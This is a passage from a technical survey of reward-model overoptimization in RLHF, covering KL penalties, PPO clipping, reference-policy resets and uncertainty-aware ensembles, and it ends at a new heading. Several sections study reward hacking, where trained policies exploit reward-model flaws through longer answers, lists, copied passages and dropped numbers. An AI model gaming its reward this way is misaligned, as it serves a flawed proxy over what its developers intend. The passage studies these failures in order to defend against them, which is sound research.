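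A benchmark closer to the intended use can better predict the trained policy's results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared 17 reward models, again with a Tulu 3 8B policy. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies' results. Accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%, even though the reward models had different base models. A useful prediction therefore doesn't always require a shared lineage.

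Part of the problem is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors are harmless to training or even help it. Weighting errors by how harmful they are usually improved the correlation with RLHF results, but the correlation could still be weak.

### Drift in the probabilities of the prompts

The usual KL penalty compares how two models respond to a prompt and ignores the probability that each model assigns to the prompt itself. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured how that probability changes during training. They multiplied the probabilities the model assigned to each token in the prompt and compared the result with the same product from before reinforcement learning.

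They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 8,500 math problems with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against other responses to the same prompt. The KL divergence for responses stayed nearly flat, while their estimate of the KL divergence for prompts rose steadily.

This change is in the text that the model would produce if it wrote the prompts itself. It is not the prompt shift in Tang and colleagues' bound, because the prompts in the training set never changed. Zhou and colleagues also used the training problems to estimate the divergence, although computing it exactly would require prompts generated by the model.

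Replacing the response penalty with a penalty on this prompt drift, and giving more weight to prompts that were typical under the original model, raised average accuracy on six math benchmarks from 27.4% to 33.6%. These averages cover sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, including some at which language models often become erratic. The experiment shows that KL on responses to the training prompts can stay flat while change elsewhere in the model grows. It doesn't show whether prompt drift makes a learned reward model less accurate, because the rewards came from checking final answers.

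## Do limits on each update limit the total drift?

PPO and similar algorithms also limit how far the policy moves in a single update. They measure that distance from the policy's most recent version, which changes with each update. A training run can therefore stay within the limit at every update and still end up very far from the reference policy.

### A KL limit on each update

A reinforcement learning algorithm collects behaviour from the current policy, estimates which choices led to more reward, and makes those choices more likely. The estimates become less reliable as the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced an algorithm, TRPO, that limits the KL divergence between the two:

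$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a \mid s)}\, A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big] \le \delta$$

For a language model, the situation *s* is the text so far and the action *a* is the next token. The advantage *A* is how much more reward the action leads to than the old policy's average in that situation. The ratio corrects for the new policy choosing different actions, but not for the different situations those actions lead to. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that limiting the change in actions also limits the change in situations. The limit δ sets the region where the trainer relies on the estimate, called the region of trust in *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019).

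TRPO approximates a method with a stronger guarantee, which *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) writes out in full. If *J* is the total discounted reward and *L* is its estimate from the old policy's data, then

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi) - C \max_{s} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}|A(s,a)|$$

The two sides are equal when the policy has not changed, so any policy that raises the right-hand side earns more reward. But with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and advantages of up to 1, the constant *C* is 39,600, so an update of 0.001 nats would need a predicted gain of about 40 to guarantee any improvement. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, which allows larger updates, and averages the KL over situations. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that performance can still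 fall in each update, but only by a limited amount that depends on δ.

These results apply to whatever reward the trainer supplies. In RLHF that is the proxy reward, so the guarantee covers how the proxy reward changes from one update to the next. An algorithm could satisfy it while the gold reward falls.

### The clipping rule

PPO replaces the KL constraint with a simpler rule. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the data. PPO maximizes

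$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\Big]$$

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective rises with ρ up to 1.2 and is flat beyond that, so there is no further reward for making the token more likely. With a negative advantage, it is flat below 0.8. Taking the minimum preserves the incentive to correct a ratio that has moved the wrong way.

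*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) says that clipping removes the incentive to leave the range, and that without a constraint the update would be too large. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) says that clipping approximates a trust region without TRPO's computationally demanding second-order calculations.

However, clipping doesn't enforce a strict limit. All tokens share one network, so an update that favours one token can push another token's ratio out of the range. In the first gradient step on a new batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect.

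Ratios inside the range can still compound, both across the tokens of a response and across updates. If every token of a 200-token response becomes 1.2 times as likely, the whole response becomes about 7 quadrillion times as likely. A token with a probability of one in 10,000 can reach 91% after 50 updates that each multiply its probability by 1.2.

### How small updates add up

For a small change Δ in a policy's parameters, the KL divergence is approximately quadratic:

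$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\, \Delta$$

The matrix *F*, called the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. TRPO uses this approximation to calculate its updates. It makes the square root of the KL divergence behave like a length, so the total depends on the directions of the updates. If *N* updates each have a KL divergence of *K*, and *c* is the average cosine of the angle between pairs of them, then

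$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{total}} \approx NK + N(N-1)\,c\,K$$

The table shows the result for 1,000 updates of 0.001 nats.

| Average cosine between updates | Total KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated directions) | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 1 (same direction) | 1,000 |

Even slight agreement between the updates matters, because there are nearly 500,000 pairs of them. Updates that reverse earlier ones can bring the total drift below 1 nat.

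These totals extrapolate from a local approximation, but *F* changes as the policy moves. For the Gaussian scores in the earlier examples, the quadratic formula is exact at any distance. But 1,000 nats would then mean an average score 45 standard deviations above the starting point, and a real reference policy has no responses that score that high.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. It allows a stricter calculation because it obeys the triangle inequality, so the total drift is at most the sum of the changes from each update. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) applies Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation to √(KL/2), to TRPO's constraint. If the KL divergence between whole-response distributions is 0.001 nats per update, each update can move the policy by at most 0.022 in total variation.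 After 45 updates, the sum of these limits exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation, and so no longer limits the drift.

TRPO's constraint also averages over the old policy's behaviour, so it only weakly limits increases in responses that the old policy rarely gives. Suppose each update moves 0.1% of the remaining probability to a response that the reference policy would give once in a trillion times. No update exceeds about 0.001 nats in TRPO's direction, but after 1,000 updates the response makes up 63% of the output. The final policy is then about 1 nat from the reference policy in TRPO's direction and about 17 nats in the direction that the RLHF penalty uses. The constraint permits this drift, but training would not usually produce it because a trainer would rarely sample such a response in the first place.

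Real training runs have followed different patterns. In the PPO runs by Gao and colleagues, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it would if the updates pointed in largely the same direction. Lambert shows a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with no KL penalty and a program checking the answers. Over about a million episodes, KL rose and then fluctuated. This difference may be because a policy can reach the maximum score on a pass-or-fail check, while scores from a learned reward model can keep rising. The experiments differ in too many ways to test this.

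Gao and colleagues could not explain why PPO's implicit penalty on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. An explicit penalty changes which policy is optimal, while a limit on each update mainly changes the speed and path of training. This difference might matter, but their experiment cannot show whether it does, because every reinforcement learning run used PPO with its implicit penalty in place.

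### Moving the reference policy

In a long run, an explicit penalty for diverging from a fixed reference policy can hold back training. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following. They used a very small KL penalty (β = 0.0001) and found that it could still come to dominate the training objective and shrink the updates. They solved this by replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained and resetting the optimizer's running averages of past gradients.

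The full recipe had eight consecutive runs. The researchers reset the reference policy when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. When they reset the policy and kept the rest of the setup the same, validation scores continued to improve. The final model gained 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles over its starting point.

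These results show that a model can keep improving well after a fixed reference would have held it back. They don't isolate the effect of moving the reference, because each reset also restarted the optimizer, and later runs changed the data, the reward or the number of samples. The rewards also came from programs. When the model began repeating answers without finishing them, the researchers added a penalty for unfinished responses.

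With a learned reward model, resets weaken the protection in a way that follows directly from the solution of the standard objective. If the first stage reaches its optimum, the policy is the reference policy reweighted by e^{r/β}. A second stage that starts from there reweights it by the same factor again:

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So *k* stages with penalty β give the same result as one stage with penalty β/*k*. In the earlier example, the reward model overrates one worthless response in 10,000, and half of the other responses are worth 0.8 and half 0.2. The table shows this example with β = 0.05 and the reference policy reset after each stage.

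| Stage | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) | Share of worthless responses | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 3.2 | 37% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 8.8 | 97% | 0.02 |

A developer who watched only the distance from the current reference would see about 1 nat at every stage, while nearly all the true reward disappeared. Actual runs may end well short of each optimum, but the penalty no longer prevents them from going further.

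The earlier error bounds still hold after a reset, but they now depend on the reward model's error on the new reference policy's responses. In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.01 on the original reference policy's responses and 0.61 on those of the policy after stage 2. The developer cannot measure the second figure without new labels, and using the first in its place would be a mistake. The reset changes the policy from which the trainer measures distance, but it does not change the region where the reward model was validated. Labeling the new policy's responses could extend that region.

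Moving the reference is not always harmful. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, it led to regions where the reward model was more accurate. The table assumes that the reward model has a flaw that every stage amplifies, but a reward model may not have such a flaw that the policy can reach.

A developer could also make the reference a running average of the policy's recent versions. If the reference moves 1% of the way towards the policy after each update, it trails the policy by about 100 updates. With updates of 0.001 nats in a constant direction, the KL from the reference settles at about 10 nats, while the KL from the starting point keeps growing. A running average therefore limits how fast the policy drifts over roughly the last 100 updates, but not how far it drifts in total.

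### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning can keep a model closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning, even without an explicit penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained one group of models to imitate correct examples and another by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They then measured how much each model had forgotten by testing it on unrelated tasks.

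When the models performed similarly on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned models lost much more. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment that the researchers could run to completion, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for changes in the network's weights. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

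The difference came from which model wrote the training examples. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. The two that trained on the model's own responses moved the model less, whether or not they also used wrong answers as negative examples. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

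They also give a theoretical reason. Among all policies that always pass a check, the one nearest to the reference policy keeps the reference policy's passing responses in their original proportions. They prove that basic policy-gradient training converges to this policy, under assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet. Supervised fine-tuning can instead pull the model towards correct answers from another source, which may be arbitrarily far from the reference policy.

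Limits on each update may help here too. In the image experiment, training steps with a larger KL divergence tended to point more in the direction that increased forgetting.

But forgetting is a different failure from exploiting a reward model. Forward KL predicted forgetting best, and it rises when a policy abandons its old responses but rises little when the policy adds unfamiliar new ones. The theorem also requires a pass-or-fail reward, so it doesn't apply to a learned reward model whose scores have no maximum. If a check has loopholes, the nearest passing policy keeps the reference policy's share of responses that exploit them. The language models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the researchers don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

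### Small updates in a long agent run

Agents for multi-step tasks are often trained on a small pool of tasks, so the same tasks are used for update after update. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps by writing and running code. At each of 90 training steps, the model attempted the same 90 tasks 32 times each. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if its result passed every unit test and 0 otherwise.

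The full recipe used one update per batch and a KL penalty against the fixed starting model, with β = 0.0001. The researchers then retrained the model, changing one setting at a time. Entropy in the table measures how varied the policy's choices are.

| Training method | Final entropy | Training reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.217 | 0.997 | 79.5 |
| No KL penalty | 0.038 | 0.984 | 72.5 |
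| Two half-batch updates per batch | 0.036 | 0.946 | 62.1 |

With one update per batch, every ratio was exactly 1 and clipping never applied, so the recipe's stability did not come from clipping. The run without a KL penalty learned almost identically to the run with one for the first half of training, but its entropy collapsed after about step 70, and the damage barely showed in the training reward.

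In the version with two updates per batch, the KL divergence between the policy that generated the data and the policy being updated averaged only 0.00016 nats, and clipping affected fewer than 0.3% of tokens. The test score still fell by 17.4 points, so small measured steps did not ensure a good final policy. But this version also made twice as many updates, each from half as much data, so Pu and colleagues do not attribute the drop to outdated data alone.

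The researchers use "policy drift" to mean that the sampling distribution moves away from the one the update assumes, and they tracked it through entropy. They did not report the total KL from the starting model, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how far the updates moved the model in total. They trained each version only once. Noise in the final test was about half a point, far less than the gaps in the table, but another training run might have ended differently.

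Lambert reports that other agent developers omit the explicit penalty, as in the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models. In TMax, a recipe he helped develop for command-line agents, a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final version has none. Instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below five.

These recipes focus on the gap between the policy that generates the data and the policy being trained. The gap can arise because long tasks finish after the policy has changed, or because generation and training run on different software that calculates slightly different probabilities. Several recipes exclude tokens where the gap is too large, instead of clipping their probability ratios. One of them, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, measures the gap by total variation because ratios are erratic for rare tokens. A token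 that goes from 0.01% to 0.03% has a ratio of 3, while one that goes from 50% to 59% has a ratio of only 1.18, even though far more probability has moved.

That makes sense for keeping the gradient reliable, but it gives little protection against a rare flaw that the evaluator overrates. If the flaw's frequency started at 0.01% and tripled with every update, it would exceed 7% after six updates, and the first few increases would produce very little total variation. Lambert considers the weaker regularization reasonable because checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models.

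## Can the reward model's own uncertainty set the limit?

An estimate of the reward model's uncertainty can set a different limit for each response, but only if the estimate is reliable for the policy's new responses. This approach, called pessimism, lowers a response's score more when the score is more uncertain, so the policy can move further where there is more evidence. Pessimism has reduced overoptimization in experiments. However, reward models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, so estimating uncertainty from how much they disagree can make a wrong score look certain.

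### Two equally rare responses

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses with the same small probability. The reward model scores the first at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.01, and the second at 1.3, with a standard error of 0.5. Raising either response to a given probability increases the KL divergence by the same amount, so the standard objective favours the higher score. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the second response about 20 times as often as the first. Subtracting one standard error from each score leaves 0.99 and 0.80, and the optimal policy then gives the first response about seven times as often as the second.

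The general rule is a lower confidence bound, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-n sampling:

$$r_{\mathrm{LCB}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

Here α is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets how cautious to be. The rule works if α is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones that the reward model may have overrated.

Pessimism is the worse bet in a single choice between the two responses. If the errors are Gaussian and nothing else is known about the responses, the second, which has the higher score, is better 73% of the time. Pessimism becomes useful when searching through many responses. Among 1,000 responses that are all worth zero, errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 push the highest score to about 1.6, which beats the reliable response's 1.0. Subtracting one standard error leaves 1.1, which still beats it, but subtracting two leaves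 0.6. A wider search therefore needs a larger λ.

### A confidence set for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) formalize this idea in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, θᵀφ(x, y). For a language model, the features φ could be the inputs to its last layer. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a reward model, chooses the weights θ̂ that make the recorded preferences most probable.

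How accurate θ̂ is in each direction depends on the comparisons in the data. Let *z*ᵢ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison *i*, and let

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^{\top}$$

The confidence set contains all weights θ that satisfy

$$\sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta)} \;\le\; f$$

The radius *f* shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and Zhu and colleagues choose it so that the set contains the true weights with high probability. The set is narrow in directions that many comparisons tested and wide in the others. The pessimistic value of a policy is the lowest value that any weights in the set give it:

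$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^{\top}u_\pi - f\sqrt{u_\pi^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}u_\pi}, \qquad u_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi] - v$$

Preferences reveal only differences in reward, so the formula measures features from a reference point *v*, such as the most common features in the data. (These formulas assume that Σ has an inverse. Otherwise, a small constant added to its diagonal gives it one.)

Suppose that in 990 of 1,000 comparisons the responses differ by one unit of the first feature, and in the other 10 they differ by one unit of the second. The penalty is then about 1.005*f* for a policy one unit from *v* in the first feature and 10*f* for a policy one unit from *v* in the second.

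The guarantee follows in one line. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest pessimistic value, π\* the best policy, and *J* the true value measured from the same reference point. If the set contains the true weights, the pessimistic value never exceeds the true one, so

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^{*}) \;\ge\; J(\pi^{*}) - 2f\sqrt{u_{\pi^*}^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}u_{\pi^*}}$$

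This guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, as does the guarantee for chi-squared penalties, which are also a form of pessimism.

Zhu and colleagues prove that there is a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons n above one. The pessimistic policy's loss on the same problem shrinks as 1/√n.

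Suppose a bad response appears in only one comparison, against a response whose true reward is 1 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the bad response still wins 27% of the time. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score the model allows, because every increase makes the recorded win more probable. A policy that maximizes the score then always produces the bad response, and thousands of comparisons between other responses would not change that. A pessimistic estimate of its reward stays low because one comparison leaves a wide range of possible rewards.

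The theory assumes fixed features and a true reward that is linear in them. Its constants are also large. If scores range from -5 to 5, the bound includes a factor of about 150. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network, and they see regularization towards the original policy as a practical way to add pessimism.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, extend the linear case to raters who differ in reliability. They estimate the reward and the raters' reliability together, calculate a confidence interval for each response's reward, and choose the response with the highest lower limit. The loss again shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

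### Using disagreement to estimate uncertainty

For neural networks, researchers often train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores *R*₁, …, *R*ₖ of such an ensemble:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{variance}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)$$

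The table compares them on two responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 3.5 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The mean favours B because one reward model overrates it, while the minimum and the variance penalty favour A.

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, using open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, differing only in their random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human labelers.

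"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" reports best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single proxy, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were flipped. Scoring each response by the ensemble's lowest reward, or by its mean reward minus a variance penalty, showed no overoptimization. Scoring by the mean alone did lead to overoptimization with the flipped labels.

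Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 to either method prevented it, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times stronger (β = 0.2), which reduced performance considerably.

The researchers also found that during PPO training with flipped labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized their mean, but only about 20% when a variance penalty was added. This suggests that optimizing the mean moves a policy towards responses on which the reward models disagree, and that the penalty can largely prevent this.

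The minimum and the variance both require the ensemble members to share a zero point, which Bradley–Terry training does not set. If one member's scores for a prompt are all much lower than the other members' scores, the minimum reproduces that member's ranking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore trained the reward models in *Helping or Herding?* with an extra term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

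Reward models can also appear to disagree more than they do because their zero points differ. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores for one factual answer about who created Superman varied widely, but some of that spread may only reflect different zero points.

Banerjee and colleagues adjust the KL penalty by multiplying each response's log density ratio by the variance of its score. The penalty is then larger for moving towards an uncertain response than for moving equally far towards a well-understood one. In a simulation with three possible responses, a policy that ignored the variance had a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% for one that used it. Their theory assumes that errors average zero and are independent between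 responses, so it does not cover mistakes that affect a whole class of responses.

Ensembles also require extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) explores uncertainty estimates that developers can add to a reward model they have already trained.

### From a distribution of rewards to a single score

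The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are special cases of one formula, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show. They start from a distributional reward model, which gives each response a probability distribution *p* over possible rewards instead of a single score. An imaginary adversary can replace *p* with a less favourable distribution *Q*, at a price of β per nat of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

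$$\tilde r = \min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\} = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The trainer then uses this effective reward in the standard RLHF objective. When β is very large, the adversary can hardly change anything and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest reward that *p* allows, which for an ensemble is the minimum. If *p* is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

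$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the KL penalty on the policy, mainly for simplicity, so a weaker KL penalty means a stronger variance penalty. The response scored 1.3 ± 0.5 has a higher effective reward than the one scored 1.0 ± 0.01 only when β is above about 0.42. At β = 0.1, their effective rewards are about 0.05 and 1.0.

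The sign of the correction depends on the adversary. If the trainer instead averages over the uncertainty, following the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty by Korbak and colleagues, the Gaussian result is μ + σ²/(2β). Uncertainty then makes a response more attractive, because the exponential weighting gives extra weight to very high possible scores. Bayesian inference alone therefore doesn't justify pessimism, which requires a separate decision to guard against the reward model being wrong.

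The Gaussian formula can be badly wrong when the distribution isn't Gaussian. For response B in the table above, the exact effective reward at β = 0.1 is about 1.0, while the Gaussian formula gives about −3.5, far below the lowest of the five scores. The variance estimate is also uncertain, with a typical relative error of 71% for five ensemble members.

The paper reports no experiments, and its recommended penalty differs greatly from the one Coste and colleagues used. For their β of 0.01, the formula gives λ = 50, but they used λ = 0.1 with their measurements of disagreement. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning λ by hand may compensate for inaccurate uncertainty estimates, and that their own value of λ depends on accurate estimates. Accurate estimates are harder to get from ordinary preference labels, because a response that 51% of people prefer can get the same label as one that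 99% prefer.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a reward model that predicts several quantiles of the reward. The median is the score, and the width of an interval between quantiles measures the uncertainty. Conformal prediction on held-out data adjusts the intervals so that they contain the right answer as often as they should, and the adjusted intervals are then used in GRPO training. But conformal guarantees normally assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones, and optimization makes them differ. An uncertainty estimate, like the reward model, is therefore validated only within a limited region. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such estimates, tests the estimates themselves but not their effect on reinforcement learning.

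### Agreement between reward models is not accuracy

The main weakness of ensembles is that their members can all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the errors of five reward models on some response each have a standard deviation of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.8. The error of their average score still has a standard deviation of about 0.92, so averaging removes little of the error. The five scores, however, typically differ from each other with a standard deviation of only about 0.45. A developer who used this disagreement to estimate the error of the average would underestimate it by about half.

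Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much ensemble members have in common. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed within each size. For each of three tasks (summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and summarizing news articles accurately), they then fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. They could then compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues.

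The largest reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out Reddit comparisons, at 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, for both Reddit summaries and dialogue. Training a policy with RLHF increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty. Disagreement was therefore a sign of drift that held-out accuracy did not reveal.

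Ensembles worked better when their reward models were more diverse. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, summaries chosen by the mean score of five separately pretrained reward models beat the starting policy's summaries in 90% of comparisons. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may share some of their errors. A separate language model, PaLM 2, also favoured ensembles but detected more reward hacking after RLHF.

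Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found little benefit from penalizing disagreement. The plain mean usually did as well as the more cautious rules, or nearly as well, and the minimum was worse overall. The results may differ because Eisenstein's reward models learned from human preferences and a fixed factuality dataset, rather than from a gold model's choices as Coste's did.

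The ensembles did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after RLHF against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. On the Reddit task, the policy's summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the posts. On the news task, they became shorter and left out numbers. Combining the reward models did not help because the individual models led to similar changes.

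Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Suppose five reward models add an average of 0.5 to the reward for each unit of some feature, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between them. For a response with *L* more units than usual, the average bonus is 0.5*L* and the standard deviation is 0.05*L*. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.45*L*, which keeps rising as *L* grows. Subtracting the variance multiplied by λ = 0.5 instead makes the bonus fall only after *L* = 200. If the feature stops being useful at *L* = 3, neither penalty stops optimization from increasing it far beyond that point.

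The confidence set for linear rewards has the same gap. It covers uncertainty about the weights but assumes that the reward is linear everywhere. If many comparisons tested a feature over a narrow range, the set treats that feature's weight as well known even for values outside the range.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. They attributed this partly to fine-tuning every member from the same language model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support that explanation, but also show that separate pretraining isn't enough. They recommend studying methods whose uncertainty estimates explicitly represent how far a response is from the preference data.

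### Can conservative training make later reward hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in a workshop paper, *Pessimism's Paradox*, that caution at one stage of training can backfire at the next. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, then trained each resulting policy further on GSM8K math problems. In this second stage, the proxy reward was the average score of three smaller reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

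In this experiment, caution means a stronger pull towards the reference policy during DPO. The experiment tests whether a policy that starts closer to its reference exploits a reward model less. It doesn't test the methods described above, because the later stage maximized the ensemble's mean with no penalty for uncertainty.

The researchers divided the proxy and true rewards by their starting values, then added up the amount by which the scaled proxy reward exceeded the scaled true reward over training, ignoring steps where it was lower. They call the total AUGC and treat it as a measure of the damage from reward hacking.

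| β in DPO | AUGC | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

To explain this, Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β makes the policy's output less varied, and that these responses fall in a narrow region where the reward models disagree more. In their account, further training then exploits that disagreement faster.

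Their measurements do little to support this explanation. The three policies had nearly the same entropy before the second stage, between 0.81 and 0.82. The proof in their appendix shows entropy rising with β, the opposite of what the first step requires. The high-β policy's responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the low-β policy's. They note this and suggest that low diversity causes the disagreement in some other way.

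A more serious problem with the damage measure is that AUGC ignores negative values, and the gap was negative for most of training. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell to −3 million. The formula would give a value like that if the first batch contained no correct answers and about a third were correct later, because it would then divide by almost zero. If that happened, nearly any correct answer would make the gap hugely negative, and the run would show little damage however much the policy exploited the reward models.

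The comparison has other weaknesses. The paper reports no repeated runs, and three unrelated results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The KL penalty in the second stage also grew with β, so the policies differed in more than their starting points. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a curve with three adjustable parameters fits three points automatically, and that a broader study would need more β values, models and tasks.

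One small experiment with these problems can't establish that conservative training causes reward hacking. It does give reason to doubt the assumption it tested, because staying close to a reference policy in one stage guarantees little about a later stage with a different reward model and a new reference. A convincing test would repeat each run with several seeds, keep the second-stage penalty the same, and report the proxy reward and the accuracy separately.

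## Why do responses grow longer, and is that a failure of the reward model?

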